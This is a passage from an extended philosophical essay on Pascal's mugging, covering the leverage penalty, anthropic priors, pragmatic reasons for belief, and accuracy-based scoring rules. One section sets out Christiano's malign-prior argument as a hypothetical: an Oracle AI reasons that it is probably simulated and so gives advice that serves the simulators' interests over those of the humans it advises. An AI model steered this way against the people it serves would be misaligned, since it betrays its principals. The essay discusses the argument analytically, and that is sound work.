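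If the victim guesses that the chance of the mugger being honest is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ units of utility. The average chance of honesty is really about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the offer is worth 0.75 times its cost and the victim should refuse. If the victim guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger must offer 1.5 × 10²⁰, which is worth more than 7,500 times the cost. The victim should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who look less trustworthy. This policy is bizarre, but the arithmetic is correct, because allowing for error raises estimates that are too low as well as reducing those that are too high. In Russell's examples the reduction is always finite, so the mugger can overcome it by offering more.

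### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more direct connection between the number of people at stake and the probability of a claim. Most people never decide the fate of a huge population, so you are unlikely to be someone who does. If 20 quadrillion people exist and only one of them meets a mugger who can harm all the others, your chance of being that one is 1 in 20 quadrillion.

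Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, turned this into a rule, the leverage penalty, which lowers the prior of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true. The argument for the rule assumes that at most ten decisions settle any one person's fate and that at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. At most 100 people are then responsible for any one person's fate, so a population of M contains at most 100M pairs of a responsible person and an affected one. Anyone responsible for X people appears in X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100M/X such people. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most 100/X.

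The exact constant hardly matters, so we can use a penalty of 1/N for N people. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of a million and N is much larger than that, the credence after the evidence is about 1,000,000/N. Multiplying this by N lives gives an expected value of about a million lives.

| Lives promised | Prior | Credence after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ |
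| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1/(3↑↑↑3) | 10⁶/(3↑↑↑3) | 10⁶ |

N, the size of the stakes, cancels out, which leaves only the strength of the evidence. The mugger therefore can't improve his offer by raising N, only by giving the victim better reasons to believe him.

On its own, the leverage penalty leaves the mugger's offer too attractive. Even with no evidence, $5 buys an expected N × 1/N = 1 life. The expected-utility sum also doesn't converge, because there is a separate hypothesis for every N and each contributes one life. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the length penalty. A hypothesis of n bits then contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 1/N × N = 2⁻ⁿ lives, and these contributions add up to no more than 1. If the mugger's story takes 10,000 bits, the victim needs enough evidence to offset those 10,000 bits, regardless of how many people are at stake.

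The speed prior produced the same cancellation by penalizing long computations. The leverage penalty is less drastic because it allows a universe of any size and penalizes only the hypothesis that you are unusually important in it.

The penalty is also fairly mild at realistic scales. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that it would make it absurdly unlikely that people today can do anything about global warming, because their actions would affect perhaps a trillion future people. But a prior of one in a trillion needs only 40 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and people have far more evidence than that about which century they live in.

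Yudkowsky considers a larger case, in which the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived determine whether the reachable galaxies will support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so offsetting it takes about 226 bits of evidence. Looking around an ordinary room on Earth can supply that much if almost none of the later centuries of life would contain such an experience. Concluding that you are also one of perhaps 10⁴ people who make a major contribution to saving that future takes only about 23 more bits. However, you can learn only when and where you live by looking around the room. Whether a given project will help is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

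The count depends on the population being finite. If the people in an infinite population are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and divided into blocks of a billion, then person 1 could decide the fate of everyone in the first block, person 2 the fate of everyone in the second, and so on. Everyone would then have a billion people in her power, even though only one person decides each fate. Yudkowsky answers that the problem may be infinity itself. That is possible, but some cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously.

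### Finding yourself among N people

A prior of 1/N can also be interpreted in terms of description length. A program that reproduces your experiences has to describe the world and then specify which of its inhabitants you are. Specifying one of N equally ordinary people takes log₂ N bits, which divides the prior by N. The leverage penalty could therefore be the part of the length penalty that comes from specifying who you are.

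This is roughly the approach of UDASSA, a theory that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected. The name stands for "universal distribution" (the Solomonoff prior) plus "absolute self-selection assumption". The theory assigns a higher prior to being someone whose world, and position in that world, can be described by a short program. Yudkowsky offers a similar picture in which each universe has a share of reality that depends on the length of its program, and that share is split among the universe's parts. He calls what is shared "magical reality fluid" as a reminder that he doesn't understand it.

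Reading the penalty this way solves a puzzle about bystanders. A woman who overhears the mugger can't save anyone herself, so a penalty on her own influence wouldn't lower her credence in his story. She might then believe him while his victim doesn't, which would fail the test of the disinterested friend. But if there are 3↑↑↑3 people and only a handful ever come within earshot of a real Matrix Lord (Yudkowsky's name for someone who runs our world as a simulation), being near one is almost as improbable as being his victim, so the bystander should be nearly as sceptical as the victim.

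Some people, however, are much easier to specify than others. A program could run the whole world and search for the one person whose decision affects everybody else. If that search takes 50 bits to write, the prior for being that person is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the prior of the world, whether N is a billion or 3↑↑↑3, so N no longer cancels. The LessWrong post *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a friend who accepts this way of weighting people. The friend said that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe was "surely a great benefit to our souls", because people near such a landmark are easier to specify.

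Nobody knows what the shortest program for a person's experiences looks like, and it may not have separate parts for the world and the person. UDASSA therefore gives the leverage penalty only limited support. Hanson's count is a better argument for the penalty, as long as the population is finite.

### Whether any evidence could be enough

*Pascal's Muggle* takes its name from an objection to the penalty. The victim refuses to pay, citing her prior of one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). The mugger's clothes turn into robes full of galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. She agrees that this is impressive but still refuses to pay.

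To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, she would need more than a googol bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, her senses would take more than 10⁹⁴ seconds to deliver them. Long before then, another explanation would become more probable than the mugger's story, for example that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and made her hallucinate the whole scene. If a googolplex people exist and only one in 10³⁰ ever hallucinates such a scene, those people will still vastly outnumber the one person who is really in it.

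The same prior could also force her to reject good physics. In the story, a colleague later finds simple equations that fit petabytes of astronomical data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. If so, people alive today might determine whether those people ever live, and the leverage penalty makes this too improbable to believe, so she tells her colleague the equations must be wrong. This is a serious objection to the prior, because the number of people who might later benefit seems to have no bearing on whether the equations are true.

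One of Yudkowsky's replies is that the victim can act sensibly without believing the mugger. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, her credence rises to a billion divided by N, and paying has an expected value of a billion lives. She therefore hands over $5 while remaining almost certain it will do no good. Her behaviour responds correctly to the evidence, but Yudkowsky found her state of mind unsatisfactory. The reply doesn't help the physicist much either, because she must also decide which equations to believe.

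His other reply is that she should reconsider the prior. Someone with well-calibrated credences should almost never see ten-billion-to-one evidence for a hypothesis she had given a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so when it happens, she has probably misjudged the evidence or the prior. Yudkowsky says that in her place he would pay, admit that he had a lot to rethink, and listen carefully to what the mugger said about probability.

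This is how sensible people react to a shock, but the mugger has a good answer. For any hypothesis h and possible observation E,

P(h) ≥ P(E) × P(h | E)

If she gives the sky a 10⁻³⁰ chance of opening, and knows that her credence in the mugger's story would then be one half, her credence in it must already be at least 5 × 10⁻³¹. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives her more than enough reason to pay him before anything happens.

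Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent and defends it on the grounds that nobody can work out every consequence of their beliefs. You might give an unfamiliar theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then raise it to 91 per cent after seeing a step in its proof, even though the theorem followed from your axioms all along. In the same way, he says, seeing a real hole in the sky could show that the prior was a mistake, which imagining one can't do. This is a fair account of how people discover mistakes. But it also means that 1/N works more like a rule for ignoring stories that come without evidence than like the victim's credence, since she already expects to abandon it if the sky opens.

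The writer Zvi Mowshowitz would also refuse at first and pay once the sky opened, but he explains this by the consequences of a policy of paying. Robbers carry guns because people hand money to robbers with guns, and they would carry bananas if people paid robbers who pointed bananas. A policy of paying anyone who names a big enough number would likewise attract liars, whereas someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get $5. Mowshowitz can therefore refuse the mugger without giving the story a probability as low as 1/N.

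One reader replied that the harm from attracting liars is tiny compared with even a small chance of saving a googolplex lives. Mowshowitz answered that people in other worlds, including the Matrix Lords themselves, face similar decisions, so a policy of paying liars could do harm there too. He may be right, but he gives no reason to think this harm grows as fast as the mugger's promises. His argument also addresses only how to act at a given credence and leaves open what the credence should be.

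### Value that does not come in people

Hanson's count works because you could have been one of the many people affected. If the mugger instead threatens to torture the victim alone for 3↑↑↑3 years, only one person is at stake, so a penalty based on the number of people doesn't apply.

The penalty can cover long lives as well as large populations if we count moments of life. According to the mugger's story, she is in the first century of a life that will last more than 3↑↑↑3 years. To apply the penalty, she has to treat her present moment as randomly selected from that life. The chance that it falls in the first century is then less than 100/(3↑↑↑3).

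Unimaginably intense pain is harder to deal with, because it could be confined to a single moment. One could answer that such pain would require an enormous brain, and then penalize influence over the brain's parts. Yudkowsky suggests counting the points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. At most about 100 in N of these points can be in a unique position to affect N others. This would protect even the paperclip AI from a mugger who offers it 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips, since each paperclip contains at least one such point.

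But the AI then has to think of itself as a random sample from everything that has causes and effects, including paperclips. People usually justify this reasoning by saying that you might have been someone else, but it is unclear what it would mean for you to have been a paperclip. Counting causes also doesn't help if utility doesn't depend on quantity. Someone could assign 3↑↑↑3 units of utility to a single symbol appearing on a screen, a case the speed prior didn't address either. The leverage penalty is therefore only a reason to doubt that you can affect vast numbers of people or things.

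### Worlds with more observers

Some ways of reasoning raise credence in hypotheses that imply large populations, and such hypotheses often have high stakes. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that many observers exist. You multiply the prior of each possible world by the number of observers in it before taking account of anything else about your situation.

Suppose a fair coin decided how many people exist, 10 if it landed heads and 1,000 if tails. Either way, one person selected at random has a button that will cure everyone's headache, and you find that you have it. Without the self-indication assumption, this is evidence for heads, because the chance of having the button is 1/10 after heads and 1/1,000 after tails. With the assumption, you start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of tails, and finding the button brings them back to even.

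| | Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Expected cures if heads | Expected cures if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assumption | 100/101 | 1/101 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| With the assumption | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 500 |

The last two columns show how much each world contributes to the expected number of cures. In the first row the contributions are equal, because the number of people cancels out, as it does under the leverage penalty. In the second row the self-indication assumption removes the penalty, and the larger world accounts for 99 per cent of the expected cures. Anyone who uses the leverage penalty against the mugger therefore needs a reason to reject this assumption.

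The assumption passes the test of the disinterested friend, because it would raise credence in the larger world just as much if nobody had a headache. So it isn't a case of inflation, though it may still be wrong. In the usual objection, physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable, and most people find this presumptuous.

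Combining the assumption with the length penalty leads to the same problem as the Goldpan prior. The weights add up to Σ 2^(−length of h) × N(h), where N(h) is the number of observers in world h. Short programs can describe worlds with 3↑↑↑3 observers or far more, so this total is infinite. We can still use the assumption to compare two particular worlds, as in the coin example, but it doesn't give the victim a credence in the mugger's story.

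### Whether momentous decisions are likely to be simulated

If future people or other civilisations simulate minds, they may prefer to simulate interesting moments. Suppose one real decision in a million is momentous, and simulators run 1,000 copies of each momentous decision and none of the others. For every million real decisions there will be 1,000 simulated ones, so before you look at the decision in front of you, your credence that you are in a simulation should be about 0.1 per cent. If you then notice that the decision is momentous, your credence should rise to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. The stakes are evidence here, with a likelihood ratio of a million.

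The hypothesis that you are in a simulation, where your choice may affect very little, gains credence. The credence that you are really deciding the fate of a civilisation is only 1/1,001, so this part of the argument has much the same effect as the leverage penalty.

But simulators could also use the simulations to influence real decisions. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* explains how with a story about an AI called the Oracle, which predicts the results of human decisions. Humans ask whether their president will approve, ten years from now, of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. On ordinary evidence, war looks better. The Oracle reasons as follows:

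1. Simulating the Oracle and its observations is cheap, and its advice at such a moment would be valuable to many civilisations. There are probably far more simulated Oracles facing this question than real ones.
2. Simulators who want real Oracles to recommend giving in can reward that advice inside their simulations, by showing the Oracle a satisfied president if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war.
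3. The Oracle can't tell whether it is simulated. If it thinks that most simulators share the aliens' values, it will predict that giving in leads to approval.

The real humans then give up their territory because of what someone might be doing in a simulation. Because the decision was important enough to be worth influencing, the simulators managed to raise the Oracle's probability for the outcome they promised.

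The AI researcher Paul Christiano originally made this argument about the Solomonoff prior, and people often call it the malign prior argument. In his version, the simulators live in a universe with simple laws, so a short program can describe their universe and then point to one of their simulations. If that program is 10 bits shorter than one that describes the real world and the predictor's place in it, the simulation gets 1,024 times as much prior probability, so one well-placed simulation might be enough.

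According to the LessWrong post, much of the trouble comes from asking the Oracle for a probability. The humans care most about what happens if the decision is real, because far more depends on it in that case. The post's author would therefore act mostly as if they were not in a simulation, even though they think they probably are.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), by a former sceptic, accepts part of the argument. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that its user is part of the world it predicts, so under it a view from inside a robot on an inhabited planet is a surprising coincidence, no more likely than a view from inside a star. Simulators would care only about places where someone makes decisions, so the simulation hypothesis explains this coincidence with little added complexity. But we already know that anything making predictions about our universe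 is inside it, and a predictor that took this into account would have less reason to suspect simulators.

The post still gives reasons to doubt that the argument works. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, since pointing to a very late time takes extra bits. The simulators need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they will never visit, and they may have to cooperate with rivals with different goals. The target's universe has to be computable, and the target has to be able to work out what the simulators want. The post's guess is that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

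Experience should count against the simulators too, since each important decision that passes without a strange intervention is some evidence that nobody is interfering. But Dai points out that the simulators could stop each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from the latest state of the undisturbed world. Someone with a normal past could then still be in a simulation where the simulators are about to interfere.

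Both the general argument and Christiano's version depend on what the simulators choose to do. The claim that large promises often come from liars is easy to check, because people have met many liars and can compare what they promised with what they delivered, but nobody has comparable records of simulators. The figure of 1,000 copies for each momentous decision was only an example. If simulators prefer to simulate ordinary moments, facing a momentous decision is evidence that you are not in a simulation.

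## Judging rewards that depend on what one believes

In the cases so far, the size of a promise affected credence only when it was evidence about whether the promise was true. Other rewards depend on what a person believes. Suppose a millionaire offers the commuter $1,000 if she is certain it will rain this morning. He will pay whether or not it rains, and his offer is not evidence about the weather, so by Bayes' rule her credence should stay at 0.2. It is less obvious that becoming certain anyway, if she could, would be unreasonable.

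### Acquiring a belief on purpose

She probably couldn't do it just by deciding to. The philosopher William Alston asked his readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony, and to see whether they could. Pascal didn't expect people to believe on demand either, so he recommended taking holy water and having masses said, writing that this "will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness".

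Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, compares control over beliefs with control over other things. Raising a hand takes only a decision. Cooking dinner takes several steps but usually works, while lowering one's blood pressure takes a long time and may fail. Pascal treats acquiring faith as similar to lowering one's blood pressure. Jackson thinks people can sometimes form a belief as they cook dinner, in a few steps that usually work, by going over the arguments for it or concentrating on the evidence in its favour.

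W. K. Clifford's best-known example is about a shipowner who talks himself into believing his ship is safe. He knows that it is old, poorly built and often in need of repair. But he reminds himself how many storms it has survived, puts his trust in Providence, and sincerely believes it is safe as he watches it leave. Clifford condemns him, and would condemn him just as much if the ship came home. Clifford's position is a strict form of evidentialism, the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports. The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected to Pascal's method on similar grounds, saying that it does "violence to one's reason and understanding".

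James's exception for questions that evidence cannot settle covers only choices that are living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both answers strike the person as real possibilities, forced if she cannot avoid choosing, and momentous if something important and hard to reverse depends on it. The commuter's choice fails James's test because she can settle the question by waiting to see whether it rains.

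James also pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Someone who suspends judgement can't be wrong, but she gives up any chance of being right. If a true belief is worth T, a false one costs F and suspending judgement is worth 0, then believing is better when

p × T > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (T + F)

If a false belief is as bad for someone as a true one is good, she should believe a claim whenever her credence in it is above 0.5. If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, she should wait until her credence passes 0.9. Two people with a credence of 0.7 can therefore differ over whether to believe the claim, even if nobody has offered either of them a reward.

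### Whether a reward is a reason to believe

Jordan's distinction between epistemic and prudential reasons leaves open whether a prudential reason can justify a belief. Many philosophers think it is the wrong kind of reason to do so. The $1,000 may justify taking a pill that would make the commuter certain of rain, but it doesn't justify the certainty. Similarly, if a tyrant threatens to shoot anyone who doesn't admire him, you have a reason to want to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him more admirable.

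Two arguments support this view. Nishi Shah argues that anyone who asks herself whether to believe that it will rain ends up asking whether it will rain, and the $1,000 has no bearing on that question. Thomas Kelly argues that whether a belief is rational depends on what it is based on, and that a belief can't be based on a payoff. The payoff may prompt the commuter to look for evidence of rain, but if she then comes to believe that it will rain, her belief is based on that evidence.

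According to Avni (2021), in *Problems with purely pragmatic belief*, the usual view is that we should believe according to the evidence and do what is right. Rinard (2017) rejects this division in *No Exception for Belief*. In Rinard's example, you are given a machine with three buttons, each of which would make you happier. One takes you to a rainforest, one plays your favourite music, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. Rinard argues that if the added happiness makes it rational to visit the rainforest and listen to the music, it makes the belief rational too. Rinard calls this principle Equal Treatment and, in later work, draws out its implications for religious belief and positive illusions.

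Evidence still matters under Equal Treatment. People with true beliefs are better at getting to meetings on time, planning for retirement and choosing houses, so they are usually better off following the evidence. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in tune, which is nearly always the right policy, but not when a tyrant will torture him for it. Rinard also distinguishes believing what it would be good to believe from wishful thinking, which is believing what one wishes were true. The two differ for the person on the cliff in the Goldpan's second reading, who may wish he could fly but would die if he believed it.

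Rinard replies to Shah that someone with the machine may know there is no afterlife and still wonder whether she should believe in one. Rinard answers Kelly with examples of beliefs that do seem to rest on their benefits. The philosopher Roger White, for example, reports that as a child he chose to believe there were no monsters under his bed because it would make his life easier.

The reply to Shah is right that pressing the button is rational, but pressing a button is an act. An evidentialist can agree and still say that the resulting belief is not rational. Rinard objects that rationality would then impose two requirements that nobody could satisfy together. That is uncomfortable, but conflicts between different standards are familiar, as when a joke is funny but cruel. Rinard's own position is also uncomfortable, since Rinard accepts that it would be rational to believe a contradiction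 if a trustworthy being promised everyone bliss provided you believed one.

A bigger problem for Equal Treatment is that judging what a belief will do for you requires other beliefs. Rinard considers a rule on which a belief is rational if it would be rational to believe that no alternative would serve your ends better. That second belief has to pass the same test, so the rule is circular. Rinard suggests accepting the circularity, because the rule still excludes some combinations, such as believing something while believing that you would be better off without that belief.

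But the rule may not exclude enough. Suppose the mugger promises endless happiness to anyone who believes he can provide it. A woman who believes him can consistently think that nothing would serve her ends better than believing him, and a woman who thinks he is lying can consistently think that trusting him would get her nothing. The rule gives no reason to prefer either set of beliefs. Someone choosing between them needs a credence in the mugger's power that doesn't come from the reward he promises for believing in it.

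### When the evidence permits more than one attitude

Jackson defends believing for practical reasons while still accepting the authority of evidence. The defence assumes permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude to a claim reasonable. One of Jackson's examples, from Blake Roeber, is about a brownish object in a distant tree that could be a bird or a plastic bag. At first you should suspend judgement. As you walk closer the evidence gradually improves, until the object flies away and you should believe it is a bird. Roeber argues that at some point in between, you could reasonably either suspend judgement or believe it is a bird.

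Jackson thinks many people are in this position about God. The arguments have gone on for centuries, and informed people disagree. In one survey, about 70 per cent of professional philosophers were atheists, but about 70 per cent of philosophers of religion were theists. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen recalled a period before his conversion when he could switch at will between picturing the universe as needing no explanation and picturing it as depending on something else.

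When two attitudes are both reasonable, Jackson argues, choosing one at random would not make it unreasonable, and it is hard to see why letting a reward decide would be any worse. Someone who dislikes the motive must still admit that the evidence is good enough for the belief.

This works if permissivism is true, but the bird example doesn't show that it is. There may be just one right moment to start believing, even if nobody can say exactly when it comes. Jackson's argument is also about belief and agnosticism, not credence. Someone who goes from agnosticism to belief for the sake of a reward can keep her credence at 0.7 throughout, and would pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on the claim both before and after. But then the size of the reward no longer matters much, because a small reward, such as a free lunch, can break a tie as well as eternal bliss can.

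Pragmatic encroachment, a more controversial idea, would give the size of the reward more influence, because it holds that the stakes can change how much evidence a belief needs. In most versions, high stakes raise the requirement, but Jackson notes that a large reward for believing could lower it. Even then, the reward would lower the credence needed for reasonable belief without changing the credence itself.

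### What a bribe does to a credence

To see what a reward for a higher credence would do, we need to measure how much accuracy the change would lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes a theory that treats credences much as decision theory treats acts, but replaces ordinary utility with epistemic utility, the purely intellectual value of having a given credence when the world is a given way.

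A scoring rule supplies such values. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the commuter's credence in rain is 0.2, she scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Without the squaring, the rule would reward the commuter for ignoring the chance of rain. If the score were just the distance, she would expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 with a credence of 0.2, but only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 if she switched to a credence of 0. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person with credence p expects a better score from p than from any other number. Nearly everyone in the field requires scoring rules to be strictly proper, although Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that this requirement cannot be part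 of a theory of which credences to choose.

The Brier score is strictly proper. If the evidence supports p and the commuter adopts q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q = p.

Now suppose the millionaire pays her b for each unit of credence, in the same units as the score, so that a credence of q earns bq. Her expected payoff is

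bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

As q increases, this changes at a rate of b − 2(q − p), which is zero when

q = p + b/2

If this number is above 1, her best credence is 1. (If she has to pay for each unit of credence, b is negative, and the best credence cannot fall below 0.)

| Payment b | Best credence in rain, if p = 0.2 | Accuracy given up | Extra payment earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
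| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

Even the smallest reward for changing a credence has some effect. Moving a credence by 0.01 reduces accuracy by only 0.0001, because the loss is the square of the change, while the reward grows in direct proportion to the change. A strictly proper score therefore encourages honesty only when no other reward depends on the credence. Someone who cared ten times as much about accuracy would move her credence a tenth as far.

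Pascal's prize is different, because God can reward belief only if he exists. A reward that comes only if the claim is true has an expected value of pbq, and the best credence is then p(1 + b/2). When the credence p is 0.01, a reward of 198 or more makes certainty the best choice. When p is 0, no reward has any effect, as in the original Wager.

In both versions she needs to know p, the credence her evidence supports, before she can calculate q. If she forgot p and treated 0.25 as what the evidence supported, a payment of 0.1 would make 0.30 look best, then 0.35, and after 16 rounds she would be certain of rain, although the calculation justified only 0.25.

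She also needs p for other decisions. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If she buys whenever the price is below q, she loses an average of (q − p)²/2 compared with using p. At a credence of 0.5, that is 4.5 cents per offer. The bribe has to cover this loss and the losses from any other mistakes she makes. She could avoid the loss by betting according to p, but then it is doubtful that she has really changed her credence.

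### Trading one truth for ten

The bribe for holding a belief can also consist of other, true beliefs. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) discusses an example that the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in 2013. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she follows her evidence and sets q to 1, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. If she manages to set q to 0, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will.

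Following the evidence gives her a squared error of 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the others, a total of 2.5. Taking the bribe gives her an error of 1 for the first child and 0 for the others. In general, with n children in the summerhouse, her expected total is

(1 − q)² + n(q/2)(1 − q/2) = 1 + (n − 4)(q/2 − q²/4)

She does best to believe what she sees if there are fewer than four children, and to deny it if there are more than four. If there are exactly four, every credence has the same expected total.

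Most people would think it absurd for Emily to deny that the child is there. Joyce and Weatherson argue that the calculation favours the bribe only because it omits most of her credences. If she is certain that the first child is absent, she must also be certain that "the first child is here and the second will come out" is false, although it is true. The children can be inside or outside in 2,048 combinations, and each set of combinations corresponds to a proposition, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions in all.

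If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of a single wrong combination. Half of all the propositions have the same truth value in that combination as in the real one, so she is exactly right about those and exactly wrong about the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.5. If she refuses, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 combinations in which the first child is present. Her credence in most of the propositions is then close to one half, and her average squared error is about 0.25. Joyce and Weatherson prove that 0.5 is the worst possible average for credences that obey the laws of probability.

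They give a more ordinary reason to count combinations. Bojan forecasts a dry week. Ankita is certain that one storm will come, and gives it a 75 per cent chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25 per cent chance of arriving on Thursday. The storm comes on Thursday. Adding up the squared errors for each day gives Bojan 1 and Ankita 1.125, so Bojan looks more accurate, although only Ankita knew that a storm was coming.

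It is less clear that every combination should count equally. Emily may reasonably care more about who is in the garden than about whether the first child is there if and only if the seventh comes out. Joyce and Weatherson reply that such preferences might justify taking the bribe practically but never epistemically.

They also admit that their proof doesn't cover bribes that require a smaller departure from the evidence. Suppose Emily's evidence makes it 50% likely that the first child is there, and the other ten will come out if she lowers that credence to 25%. Her expected error, averaged over all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions, falls from about 0.25 to 0.16, so she should accept the bribe if accuracy is all that matters.

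Selim Berker would forbid all such trades, because he thinks a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs is irrelevant to whether it is a good belief. Joyce and Weatherson answer that this restriction would also rule out a good argument for consistent credences. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain has an average squared error of 0.26 whether or not it rains, and would lower it to 0.25 by changing both credences to 0.5. One of the two credences always becomes less accurate, so the argument depends on adding up accuracy across propositions.

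One can keep that argument without letting the imps affect what Emily should believe. Changing the two credences about rain does not affect the weather, while Emily's credence causes the children to come out. If she compares credences while holding the facts fixed, she gets no credit for truths she creates, and her best credence in the first child is the one her evidence supports. Levine's correction for optimistic planning worked in much the same way, by holding the probabilities of chance events fixed.

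### Priors for learning and priors for deciding

The commuter and Emily both start with a credence that their evidence supports. Vassend (2017), in *Goals and the Informativeness of Prior Probabilities*, argues that a person's goals can affect the prior she should start with. She may want to learn which hypothesis is true, or she may use the hypotheses only to predict something else, as someone planning a walk might use air pressure to predict rain.

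Vassend compares a rise in credence from 0.0001 to 0.1001 with a rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Both add 0.1, so they have the same effect on the expected utility of any act. But the first requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100, while the second requires a ratio of only 1.5. For someone trying to learn the truth, the first change is far larger. Vassend concludes that a learner should measure changes in credence by their ratio and a decision-maker by their difference.

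This affects the prior because some Bayesians think a prior should add as little information as possible to what a person already knows. The least informative prior maximises −Σ p log p if we measure changes by ratio, and 1 − Σ p² if we measure them by difference. Suppose all you know about a die is that its rolls have averaged 5.

| Number rolled | Prior for learning | Prior for deciding |
|---|---|---|
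| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

The two priors can differ even for someone who knows nothing. For a coin of unknown bias, the prior for deciding treats every bias as equally likely, so it gives a 20 per cent chance that the coin lands the same way more than nine times in ten. The prior for learning gives about 41 per cent.

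Vassend doesn't let a hypothesis gain credence from the utility it promises. A person's goal determines which of two formulas to use, but neither formula contains the person's utilities. Someone who wins a prize for rolling a six and someone who wins it for rolling a one should use the same probabilities if they have the same kind of goal. Vassend criticises an older proposal, which measured information by its effect on a person's expected utility, for breaking this rule. On that proposal, the supposedly least informative prior sometimes puts all its probability on a single hypothesis.

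Vassend also warns against using the prior for deciding when betting on the die itself, because anyone who bets on a hypothesis cares whether it is true. So by the side-bet test, only the prior for learning contains credences.

The zeros are a problem even for someone who isn't betting. Suppose the number rolled sets the flow of coolant in a machine, and a 1 would wreck the machine, a loss of 1,000 units. With the prior for learning, the expected loss is about 20 units, so a safety valve that costs 10 is worth buying. With the prior for deciding, the expected loss is zero, so the operator wouldn't buy the valve. Vassend could reply that the operator cares whether a 1 comes up and so should use the prior for learning. But the same reasoning applies to anyone whose decision depends on an improbable outcome, including anyone who faces a choice like Pascal's.

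## Judging the view that probabilities measure how much one cares

Vassend lets a person's goals influence her prior. Some writers go further and treat probability itself as a kind of value. On their view, the commuter's credence of 0.2 in rain is the weight she gives to rainy mornings when she makes plans, and it may not measure anything else. If it doesn't, it is unclear what inflation would be, because she has no separate credence for the stakes to distort.

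### What choices can reveal

The argument for this view starts from the formula for expected utility. If a is an act and s is a state of the world, such as rain, then

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Pick any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply the state's probability by k(s), then divide the results by their total, Z = Σ p(s)k(s), so that they add up to 1. Finally, divide every utility in that state by the same k(s). The new expected utility is

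EU′(a) = Σ [p(s)k(s)/Z] × [u(a, s)/k(s)] = EU(a)/Z

Z is the same positive number for every act, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. For the commuter, before she looks outside, let k be 4 for rain and 1 for dry weather.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original credence** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Take the umbrella | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| **Rescaled credence** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
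| Take the umbrella | −0.75 | −3 | −1.875 |
| Leave it at home | −2.5 | 0 | −1.25 |

We can describe a person who leaves her umbrella at home as fairly confident that it will stay dry, or as undecided about the weather but less concerned about what happens to her when it rains.

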